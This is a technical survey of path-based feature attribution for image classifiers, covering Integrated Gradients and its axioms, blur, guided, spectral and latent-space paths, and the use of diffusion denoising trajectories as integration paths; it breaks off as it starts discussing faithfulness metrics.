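# Diffusion-model denoising trajectories as integration paths for feature attribution

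## Path attribution and diffusion models: the basics

Path attribution methods explain a single prediction of an image classifier. They start from an uninformative picture, called the baseline, gradually turn it into the input image, and add up the classifier's gradients along the way. Each pixel gets a score, and the grid of scores is the attribution map. The best-known version, Integrated Gradients (IG), dates from 2017 and usually cross-fades from a black picture to the input. Since 2024, several groups have replaced the cross-fade with images from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. They hoped that more natural intermediate images would give maps that are cleaner and more faithful to what the classifier's output depends on. Evaluating whether they do requires some knowledge of both the path integral and the denoising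 process, which were developed in separate literatures.

### From one score to a map

An image classifier takes a photograph, such as one of a corgi, and outputs one number for each class. Let $x$ be the photograph, written as a list of pixel values, and let $f(x)$ be the number for the class "corgi". A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values. Attribution divides the credit for $f(x)$ among these values.

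The gradient of $f$ at the photograph measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, but it fails as an attribution wherever the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output. The paper instead adds up the gradients along a path from a starting point where the information is missing to the input. In the example, the gradient contributes a total of 1 between 0 and 1 and nothing after that, so $x$ gets full credit.

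That starting point is the baseline, written $x'$. Let $\gamma(u)$ be a path of images with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, where $u$ measures progress from 0 to 1. Pixel $i$ then receives

$$\Phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(u))\;\frac{d\gamma_i}{du}\,du .$$

The first factor is how sensitive the output is to pixel $i$ at the current image, and the second is how fast pixel $i$ is changing at that point. If either factor is zero, the pixel adds nothing to its score at that moment, however large the other factor is. Scores can also be negative. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the scores were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with positive scores around the rim of each lesion and negative scores inside it.

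The scores have a fixed sum, and the proof takes two lines. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

$$\frac{d}{du} f(\gamma(u)) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(u))\;\frac{d\gamma_i}{du},$$

and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property is called completeness. If the class score is 0.9 for the photograph and 0.0 for the baseline, the pixels' attribution scores add up to 0.9. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient does not exist, but completeness still holds as long as the path does not run along them.

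IG is the special case in which the path is the chord, the straight line $\gamma(u) = x' + u(x - x')$. Every pixel then moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, which comes out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + u(x - x')\big)\,du .$$

A program cannot evaluate infinitely many gradients, so it picks a finite list of images along the path, the waypoints $\gamma_0, \gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_m$, and computes

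$$\Phi_i \approx \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma_k)\,\big(\gamma_{k+1,i} - \gamma_{k,i}\big).$$

Each term is a gradient times a step displacement. Summing a term over the pixels approximates the change in output from one waypoint to the next, and these changes add up to the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation network. They advise checking that the scores add up to the difference in output and using more steps if they don't.

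The integral depends on which images the path passes through and in what order, but not on the pace. If the path moves more slowly through a region, the longer time spent there exactly offsets the lower speed. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) include this independence from pace among the properties they require of any attribution rule. The pace does affect the finite sum, because it determines where the waypoints fall.

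### What a different path can change

By completeness, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, which depends only on the two endpoints. Generating a different path between them can therefore change only how this total is divided among the pixels.

The smallest example has two "pixels" and the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The total to share out is 1. The sensitivity to $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, and the other way round. Along the chord both variables equal $u$ and move at speed 1, so each receives $\int_0^1 u\,du = 1/2$. Now move $x_1$ first and $x_2$ afterwards. While $x_1$ moves, $x_2$ is still zero and the output does not react, so $x_1$ gets 0. By the time $x_2$ moves, $x_1$ is already 1, and $x_2$ collects everything. Other routes give other divisions:

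| Route from (0,0) to (1,1) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chord | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Curve $(u, u^2)$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $x_2$ rises to 2, $x_1$ rises to 1, $x_2$ falls back to 1 | 2 | −1 |

The scores in each row add up to 1. In the last row, $x_2$ overshoots and comes back, and it gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output anywhere on the path.

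The example also shows the error of the finite sum. With 20 equal steps along the chord and the gradient taken at the start of each step, each variable gets 0.475, so the total is 0.95 instead of 1.

None of this happens when the variables do not interact. Suppose $f(x) = b + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots$, a constant plus a separate function of each pixel. The sensitivity to pixel $i$ then depends on pixel $i$ alone, and its integral is

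$$\int_0^1 g_i'(\gamma_i(u))\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{du}\,du = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$$

on every path, detours and overshoots included. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, use this case to locate the source of path dependence. It comes entirely from interactions between features, places where the effect of one pixel depends on the value of another. An image classifier has a great many of those, since a single pixel means little without its neighbors, so in practice the choice of path can matter a good deal.

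### Two choices: where to start and how to travel

Kavak and Wachinger write any path as a chord plus a deviation,

$$\gamma(u) = (1-u)\,x' + u\,x + \xi(u), \qquad \xi(0) = \xi(1) = 0 .$$

The baseline $x'$ and the deviation $\xi$ are separate choices. The quantity to be explained depends on the baseline but not on the deviation, which only affects how that quantity is divided among the features.

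The effects of the baseline and the path are easy to confuse from the map alone. For $x_1 x_2$, moving the baseline to $(1,0)$ and taking the straight path to $(1,1)$ gives scores of $(0,1)$, because $x_1$ never changes and the total is still 1. Keeping the baseline at $(0,0)$ but taking a bent path that moves $x_1$ first gives the same scores. Anyone who changes both the baseline and the path at once therefore cannot tell from an improved map which change was responsible.

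Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline image that has a class score near zero and contains no signal. A black image meets both conditions. They note that pure noise represents the absence of objects equally well, though black may give cleaner edges. Because the IG formula contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a black baseline always gives zero attribution to pixels that are already black in the photograph. A noise baseline raises the question of which noise to draw. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual solution, which is to draw several noise images, compute IG from each and average the maps. Completeness still holds, with the averaged scores summing to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines.

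### The axioms and how far they reach

Completeness is one of several axioms, or properties that a reasonable attribution method should have. Sundararajan and colleagues took many of these from economics, where economists use the same integral, called Aumann–Shapley, to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants.

Sensitivity(a) requires a nonzero score for a pixel if the input and baseline differ only in that pixel and their outputs differ. The plain gradient fails this, as the ReLU example showed. Sensitivity(b), or the dummy axiom, requires a zero score for any pixel on which $f$ does not depend. Linearity requires the map for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their maps. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same map, even if they are built differently. Otherwise, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations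 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out, the scores could carry information about the architecture. Finally, symmetry requires two pixels to get equal scores if swapping them never changes $f$ and they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. In the $x_1 x_2$ example, the chord satisfies symmetry but the one-at-a-time routes violate it.

The 2017 paper also claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together, and that IG is the only single-path method that also preserves symmetry. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a gap in the first claim. The theorem behind it comes from cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises and no share is negative. Neither condition holds for a neural network. The theorem also covers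 only monotone paths, where each pixel moves in one direction from its baseline value to its final value. Paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, so the axioms don't single out monotone paths. To restore the result, Lundstrom and colleagues add another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no pixel get a negative score if moving pixels toward the input never lowers the output. The overshooting route in the table violates this axiom. The paper also notes that, according to earlier work by Lerma and Lucas, the straight line is not the only single path that meets all the original requirements.

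A path that doubles back can also violate Sensitivity(a). The 2017 paper derived this property from completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the derivation works only for monotone paths. For example, take $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$, so that only $x_1$ differs and the output goes from 0 to 1. Suppose the path raises $x_2$ to 1, then raises $x_1$ to 1, then lowers $x_2$ back to 0. The output stays at 0 during the first leg because $x_1$ is zero, and during the second because $1 - x_2$ is zero. It rises only in the third leg, so $x_2$ receives all the attribution even though it ends where it began. The scores still sum to 1, so completeness is a weaker safeguard for a path that doubles back than for a straight one. Still, being able to attribute importance to an unchanged pixel may sometimes be useful, since IG with a black baseline always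 gives black pixels a score of zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed smooth path, the integral above is the only rule that satisfies completeness, linearity, a version of the dummy axiom and invariance to the speed at which the path is traversed, provided that each pixel's score depends only on that pixel's own contributions along the path. The proof needs a technical condition on the available functions, which can fail if the path crosses itself. They conclude that choosing the path determines the formula, but the theorem doesn't help with choosing the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, gives a similar caveat about the uniqueness results for IG, each of which fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

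Reasonable attribution methods can give different answers for the same function. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller value and so determines the minimum. The Shapley–Shubik method, which changes the variables one at a time and averages over every order, gives each variable 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

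### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns from ruined pictures. In the forward process, one takes a clean image $x$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, an independent draw from the bell curve for every pixel. The mixture at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\;x + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\;\epsilon .$$

Here the subscript on $x$ counts noise steps, not pixels. The numbers $a_t$ form the noise schedule and fall from 1, for a clean image, to nearly 0. Given $x$, the mixture has mean $\sqrt{a_t}\,x$ and variance $1 - a_t$ in every pixel. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) scaled pixel values to the range from −1 to 1 and used 1,000 steps. Their schedule ends with $a_t$ at about 0.00004, so the image has a weight of roughly 0.006 in the last mixture, which is almost entirely noise. The weights on the image and the noise do not generally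 add up to 1, unlike those of a cross-fade. At $a_t = 1/2$, each is about 0.71. So even when the image and the noise are held fixed, the mixtures follow an arc rather than a straight line, and the schedule helps determine which images a path visits.

The learned part is the denoiser, a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ that estimates the noise in a noisy image. Training repeats one exercise. The program draws a picture from the data, a random step and some noise, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, by rearrangement:

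$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - a_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{a_t}} .$$

To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works down to $x_0$. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, put a whole family of samplers into one update rule:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_{t-1} - \sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \sigma_t z .$$

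At each step, the sampler estimates the clean image, adds back a smaller amount of the estimated noise, and adds fresh noise $z$ scaled by $\sigma_t$. One positive setting of $\sigma_t$ gives DDPM, the random sampler of Ho and colleagues. Two DDPM runs from the same starting noise can produce very different images. Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ gives DDIM, a deterministic sampler in which the starting noise determines the final image. Both samplers use the same trained network.

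DDIM has two properties that matter for attribution. First, it needs relatively few steps. Song and colleagues used 20 to 100 steps to generate pictures of comparable quality to those of a 1,000-step model, and fewer steps mean fewer points at which to compute a gradient. Second, it can run in reverse, which a random sampler cannot. Its update is close to a standard numerical method for a differential equation, so one can follow the equation from a given picture back to the noise that would generate it, a process called inversion. Song and colleagues inverted test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and then regenerated them. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error per value was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000. The typical error was therefore about 12 percent of the brightness range with 10 steps and about 1 percent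 with 1,000.

### Classifier guidance

An unguided sampler produces a picture of anything in its training data. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steer it toward a chosen class $y$ with the gradient of a classifier. If an ordinary random step draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$, the guided step draws

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t),\; \Sigma\big).$$

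The shift has a derivation. Steering toward $y$ means multiplying the Gaussian for the next image by the classifier's probability of $y$. If one approximates the logarithm of that probability by a straight line near $\mu$, the product is again a Gaussian with the same variance and a displaced mean. The approximation gets better as the steps get smaller. DDIM draws nothing at random, so there the gradient enters through the noise estimate, which becomes

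$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \sqrt{1 - a_t}\;\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

With the scale $s = 1$ and a diffusion model without class labels, the classifier gave the finished pictures a probability of around 50 percent for the intended class, but they did not look like that class to a human. Larger scales raised the probability close to 100 percent and made the pictures look like the intended class, but reduced their variety. As $s$ increased from 1 to 10, precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall, the share of real pictures that the generator covers, fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

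The guiding classifier must supply a gradient at every noise level, so it has to work on noisy images. Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on the same noisy mixtures as the diffusion model, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) still lists such a classifier as part of the method. The ordinary image classifiers whose predictions people want explained have usually learned from clean photographs, so using one network for both jobs is a substantive decision. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) also raises the concern that guided sampling resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone follows a classifier's gradient to raise a class score without putting the object into the picture. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance scale $s$ tenfold without producing adversarial examples, but their results at $s = 1$ show that a classifier's probability may not match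 what is visible in the picture.

### A denoising run as a path

Every run of a diffusion sampler leaves behind a list of images $x_T, x_{T-1}, \dots, x_0$. It begins with noise, which Sundararajan and colleagues had already accepted as a picture of nothing, and it ends with a recognizable scene. Path attribution needs a list of that kind. One can hand each image to the classifier under study, take the gradient of its class score, and form the usual sum,

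$$\Phi_i \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_t)\,\big(x_{t-1,i} - x_{t,i}\big),$$

with the noise as baseline and the denoised images as waypoints. The attraction is that the later waypoints, at least, should look more like photographs than a half-darkened picture does.

The substitution works only under certain conditions. Joining the waypoints with straight segments always gives a valid path, and the exact integral along it is complete. The sum with one gradient per segment is close to that integral only if the class score is nearly linear over each segment, which is a strong assumption for the jagged steps of a random sampler. Pixel values also rise and fall during denoising, so the path is generally not monotone and loses the guarantees that depend on monotonicity. Most important, the scores add up to $f(x_0) - f(x_T)$, where $x_0$ is the image at the end of the run.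 By default, a sampler generates a new image, so to explain a given photograph, a method has to steer the run to that photograph or start from it and invert.

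## Why the straight line was thought inadequate

Researchers had criticized IG from a black image on three grounds before anyone used diffusion paths. First, black pixels get no credit because they equal the baseline. Second, gradients fluctuate along the path, which leaves speckle in the attribution map. Third, the partly darkened images along the path are off-distribution, so the classifier's gradients on them may be unreliable. These problems have different causes and remedies, though papers often conflate them. Only the third is a reason to use a generative model, meaning a network that produces realistic images.

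### Dark pixels

Critics object that integrated gradients (IG) gives no attribution to pixels that match the baseline. This follows from the IG formula, which multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. For example, IG from a black baseline cannot show that a classifier recognizes a black cat by its fur. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) illustrates the bias with a photograph of a baboon. With a black baseline, the map emphasizes the lighter parts of the animal. With a grayscale copy of the photograph as the baseline, it emphasizes the pink face and bottom, where the color differs most from gray. Whether this is an error depends on the question, since a black pixel has not changed relative to a black image.

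The obvious remedy is to use another baseline and keep the path straight. Xu and colleagues averaged the maps from a black and a white baseline and compared them with hand-drawn boxes around the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Averaging raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, from 0.710 to 0.729, but on retina images the AUC fell from 0.828 to 0.818. Averaging over noise baselines did not improve their ImageNet results, although a later Google study found that it raised the AUC from 0.655 to 0.689.

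### Speckle

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) also looked for the source of the speckle. The output's rate of change along the straight path is a sum over pixels, and it can be near zero even when individual terms are large, such as +5 for one pixel and −5 for another. In the image they plotted, the output barely changed over the last 70 percent of the path, yet the gradient remained large. The gradients at different points along the path pointed in similar directions, so the same irrelevant pixels kept accumulating credit instead of having their contributions average out. Completeness does not prevent this, because it constrains only the total, in which positive and negative specks cancel.

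Those plots each show a single image. For a larger test, Kapishnikov and colleagues computed attributions around closed loops, from a photograph to one random point, then to another, then back to the photograph. They argue that every pixel should score zero around such a loop, because each loop has a reverse with opposite scores, so the average over all loops is zero. With 50 loops for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, the mean squared error of IG was between 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ and 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ on three classifiers. Their own method, Guided IG, reduced it by a factor of 3.6 to 5.2. The test confirms that IG's scores depend on the path, but it doesn't establish which pixels the classifier relied on. A function without interactions between pixels would have zero error on any path.

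### Off-distribution waypoints

The third complaint starts from researchers' common assumption that realistic images, a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, lie on or near a thin curved surface called the data manifold. A straight line between two points on a curved surface generally leaves the surface. Training does not directly constrain the classifier off the surface, so its gradients there could be anything. DDPath, the first diffusion path, was meant to address this complaint.

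The evidence against the straight line is weaker than the argument against it. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) compare two paths from a black image to an image of a dog. On the straight path, the class score rises sharply early and then plateaus, and they attribute much of IG's noise to that plateau. But a plateau describes how the model's output responds, and it could also occur along a path of natural images.

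Xu and colleagues tried to measure how natural a path is. For 50 photographs in each of 100 classes, they recorded the last wrong label the classifier gave before it settled on the right one. They then counted the steps between the wrong label and the right one in WordNet, a tree of word meanings, reasoning that a natural path should pass through plausible alternatives. The average distance was 9.17 for IG from noise and 8.59 for a path of blurred images. The difference was narrowly significant in their test, and it concerns labels rather than attribution scores.

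More direct evidence comes from outside vision. In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) study a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and genetic variants. They found large, erratic gradients where the straight path passes through combinations of variants that no one in the training data carries. Their remedy, which needs no generative model, is to route the path through the genotypes of real people, each close to the next. They exclude any genotype that would change a variant on which the baseline and the input agree, which prevents that variant from receiving attribution. This method doesn't suit photographs, because two pictures of different dogs differ in nearly every pixel, so a gradual path between natural images has to be synthesized.

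The gradient may not be meaningful even at a natural waypoint. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) constructs a case in which, at points on the data manifold, the classifier's gradient is perpendicular to the manifold with probability one half. *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with FreeMCG, a method that uses a diffusion model to approximate the gradient projected onto the manifold. FreeMCG needs only the classifier's outputs and does not build a path.

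### Repairs without a generative model

Blur IG, which Xu and colleagues introduced, starts from the photograph blurred until no content is left and sharpens it step by step. Let $L(\alpha)$ be the photograph after a Gaussian blur of strength $\alpha$. Blurring follows the equation by which heat spreads,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \tfrac{1}{4}\nabla^2 L,$$

where $\nabla^2 L$ measures how each pixel differs from its surroundings. Putting this speed into the path integral gives

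$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial f}{\partial L_i}\;\tfrac{1}{4}\,(\nabla^2 L)_i\; d\alpha .$$

A pixel receives attribution when it is becoming distinct from its neighbors and the output is sensitive to it. A black pixel on a light background changes along the blur path, so Blur IG also addresses much of the complaint about dark pixels. The path adds coarse detail before fine detail, so the point at which a class score rises suggests what scale of detail the model uses. The score for "steel arch bridge" rose mostly while the blur radius fell from 6 to 3 pixels, while the score for "Maltese dog" rose only below 3, presumably because dog breeds differ in fine detail.

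Xu and colleagues chose blurring because it only destroys structure. As the blur increases, no local maximum in brightness rises and no local minimum falls, so no new edges or textures appear. They cite a theorem that the Gaussian is the only symmetric smoothing filter with this property, given some conditions on how successive blurs combine. Their most persuasive example is a container that the classifier classified as "eggnog". Blur IG attributed the prediction to the packaging label, while IG from noise attributed it to the top of the container. When similar containers had no packaging label, the classifier classified them as "water jug", so the label affected the prediction. On ImageNet, Blur IG reached an AUC of 0.738, only slightly more than the 0.729 for IG averaged over black and white baselines. Blur IG also has its own bias, toward shapes and outlines.

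Guided IG goes after the speckle. At each step, it computes the gradient at the current image and looks at the pixels that have not yet reached their final values. It moves the 10 percent with the smallest absolute gradients toward the photograph, leaves the rest alone, and repeats. The aim is a path that minimizes

$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{du} \right| du ,$$

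the total of all contributions regardless of sign. Finding the best such path would require knowing the classifier's output everywhere, so the rule is a greedy approximation. No pixel ever moves away from its final value, so the path is monotone and keeps the guarantees that depend on that. It does not keep linearity in general, because the path now depends on the classifier, and the sum of two networks may lead to a third path.

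For $f = x_1x_2 + 0.1\,x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the straight line gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and $x_2$ a score of 0.6. At the baseline, the gradient is 0 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, so Guided IG moves $x_1$ all the way to 1 first, which leaves the output unchanged. It then moves $x_2$, which receives the full 1.1. Because of the small $0.1\,x_2$ term, $x_1$ scores 0 even though most of the output depends on it. Moving pixels while their gradients are small tends to produce sparse maps whether or not the omitted pixels mattered, so a clean map is weak evidence for the method.

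Guided IG raised the AUC from 0.655 to 0.712 on ImageNet with an Inception classifier, but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.619 on retina images. Kapishnikov and colleagues then added anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through. With 20 anchors, the retina score rose to 0.863 and the ImageNet score fell to 0.696. SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the maps for many noisy copies of the photograph, raised ordinary IG's score on ImageNet to 0.773 without changing the path. Guided IG also doesn't make the waypoints look more natural. Midway along the path, pixels at their final values sit beside black ones, which is arguably less like a photograph than a uniformly dimmed picture.

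Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, get a coarse-to-fine order by linear algebra. They treat each color channel of the difference $x - x'$ as a matrix and split it by singular value decomposition into simple patterns,

$$x - x' = \sum_{j} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. The first $k$ patterns add up to the closest approximation to the difference that $k$ such patterns can give. In natural images, the large patterns tend to hold the overall layout and the small ones the texture and noise. Spectral IG fades the patterns in from largest to smallest. Pattern $j$ starts to appear at progress $(1-\omega)(1 - \sigma_j/\sigma_1)$ and is complete after a further $\omega$. With the paper's setting of $\omega = 0.4$, the largest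 pattern fades in between 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as large between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between 0.6 and 1. At $\omega = 1$, all the patterns fade in together and the method becomes IG.

Spectral IG usually starts from a black image, but its path need not be monotone. Suppose the difference between the image and the baseline is the 2-by-2 matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Its largest pattern has the value 0.45 in the lower right corner, so a pixel that is black at both ends of the path brightens and then darkens again. That pixel can therefore receive credit, but the method loses the guarantees that require a monotone path. Spectral IG takes about 16 percent longer to run than IG. Kim and colleagues say that the optimality of the approximation justifies the order of the patterns but does not make the scores faithful.

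### Paths through a latent space

Other methods use a variational autoencoder (VAE) to try to keep the waypoints natural. Its encoder network compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder network turns such a code back into an image. If the decoder produces mostly realistic images, a path through the latent space gives a sequence of such images. Enhanced IG uses the simplest path, a straight line between the latent codes of the baseline and the input.

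Manifold IG looks for a geodesic, the shortest route along the surface of images that the decoder can produce. If $g$ is the decoder and $z(u)$ a path of latent codes, the length to minimize is

$$\int_0^1 \left\| J_g(z(u))\, z'(u) \right\| du ,$$

where the matrix $J_g$ contains the decoder's derivatives. The integral adds up how much the decoded picture changes from moment to moment. An algorithm adjusts a list of intermediate codes to shorten the route, decodes them, and integrates the classifier's gradients over the resulting images.

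On photographs of pets, Zaher and colleagues report an infidelity of 1.86 for Manifold IG, against 7.65 for IG and 6.41 for Blur IG. Infidelity is the squared error in using the attribution scores to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. Manifold IG's maps also changed less under attacks that alter an image imperceptibly to distort its IG map, though these attacks were not designed to fool Manifold IG. Two features of the set-up favor the method. Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on images that had passed through the VAE, so the decoded waypoints resembled the training data by construction. They also added plain black and plain white images to the VAE's training set because it could not reproduce them otherwise, and a black image counts as natural in this set-up only because of that addition.

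Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, propose MA-GIG, which applies the rule of Guided IG in the latent space. They argue that changing a few pixels at a time almost always takes an image off the manifold, because neighboring pixels in real images vary together. Changing one latent variable alters many pixels in a coordinated way.

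1. Encode the baseline and the input, and start at the baseline's code.
2. Decode the current code, take the classifier's gradient at that image, and carry it back through the decoder to get a gradient for each latent variable.
3. Move the 5 percent of latent variables with the smallest gradients toward their values in the input's code.
4. Repeat, for a path of 200 steps in all, and decode every code into a waypoint.
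5. Replace the first and last waypoints with the real baseline and the real input, and sum gradient times displacement over the pixels.

The replacement is needed because a VAE does not reproduce an image exactly. Without the replacement, the scores would add up to the difference between two reconstructions.

The researchers tested MA-GIG on ImageNet, pets and flowers with three ordinary classifiers. Their main measure was DiffID. One reveals the pixels of a photograph in order of their scores and averages the classifier's confidence, then does the same while removing them in that order, and subtracts the second average from the first. Higher is better. MA-GIG came first among eight methods in eight of the nine combinations. The results for one classifier, ResNet18, allow a comparison of its two ingredients:

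| Method | Space | Order of moves | ImageNet | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | pixels | all together | 0.154 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Guided IG | pixels | small gradients first | 0.253 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Enhanced IG | latent | all together | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.170 |
| MA-GIG | latent | small gradients first | 0.267 | 0.464 | 0.239 |

Making the waypoints more natural by decoding them did not improve the maps by itself. Enhanced IG scored slightly below IG on all three collections. On ImageNet, the guided order accounts for nearly 90 percent of MA-GIG's gain. On pets, neither the decoder nor the guided order helps alone, but together they raise the score by 0.085.

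In the same tests, Manifold IG scored 0.349 on pets with ResNet18, worse than IG, and took 47 seconds per image, against 5 for MA-GIG and 1 for IG. The score may understate how well Manifold IG can perform, since Kim and colleagues ran only two rounds of geodesic optimization, which probably left the path close to that of Enhanced IG.

They also checked whether MA-GIG's waypoints were more natural than Guided IG's. In the classifier's internal representation, 57 percent of MA-GIG's waypoints were close to real images, compared with 40 percent of Guided IG's. A statistical distance to the distribution of real images was almost the same for both, at 29.8 for MA-GIG and 29.9 for Guided IG. Neither check included the chord, so they don't show how unnatural its images are. Of the four autoencoders they tried on ImageNet, the one with the smallest reconstruction error had the lowest DiffID, and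 so gave the worst maps by that measure.

The MA-GIG paper does not include Blur IG in its comparison, but the Spectral IG paper, by the same four researchers, does. IG has the same score in both papers with ResNet18 on pets, which suggests that the set-ups match. In that test, Blur IG scored 0.546 and Spectral IG 0.521, both well above MA-GIG's 0.464. Both also beat MA-GIG with ResNet18 on flowers, though MA-GIG is ahead with another classifier, VGG16. Two methods that use only the photograph itself often did better than MA-GIG, so the case for a generative model was far from settled.

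### Blurring and adding noise

Blurring and adding noise both remove information from a photograph gradually, and both hide fine detail first. Blurring fades fine patterns more than coarse ones. Under the heat equation, light and dark stripes with spatial frequency $k$ fade by the factor $e^{-\alpha k^2/4}$, so doubling the frequency quadruples the exponent. The forward process of a diffusion model scales every pattern by the same $\sqrt{a_t}$ and adds noise of equal strength at all frequencies. Since fine patterns are usually fainter in photographs, the noise hides them first.

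Blurring and noise both remove detail from an image. Blurring adds no new structure, but noise adds many new extrema, which Xu and colleagues blame for false credit in IG maps from noise baselines, such as scattered spots outside a starfish.

Blurring and adding noise also differ in how they can be reversed. Undoing a strong blur directly requires multiplying the faded patterns by enormous factors, which also amplifies any rounding error. Blur IG doesn't need to undo a blur, because the original photograph is available and can be blurred to any degree. A standard diffusion model is trained to reverse added noise, so it has not learned to sharpen a blurred photograph.

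A path generated entirely by a standard diffusion model must therefore start from noise. This avoids the problem with dark pixels, because a black pixel almost never matches the noise it starts from, but a straight line from any noise baseline would avoid it too. The early images on the path are also very noisy, so they are off-distribution for a classifier trained on clean photographs.

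## How the faithfulness of an attribution map is measured

A diffusion path replaces one kind of off-distribution image with another, so it is useful only if the finished maps are better. The scores quoted so far came from two different kinds of test. Xu and colleagues compared maps with hand-drawn boxes around objects, while Kim and colleagues covered up pixels and recorded the classifier's output. These tests can disagree, because a map can highlight the object without reflecting what the classifier used.

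### Why there is no answer key

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real photograph. A person can outline the corgi, but the classifier may have relied on the leash or the lawn, and a faithful map would then highlight those. Even complete knowledge of the classifier's function would not determine the correct map, because two reasonable rules can divide the credit differently, as they did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

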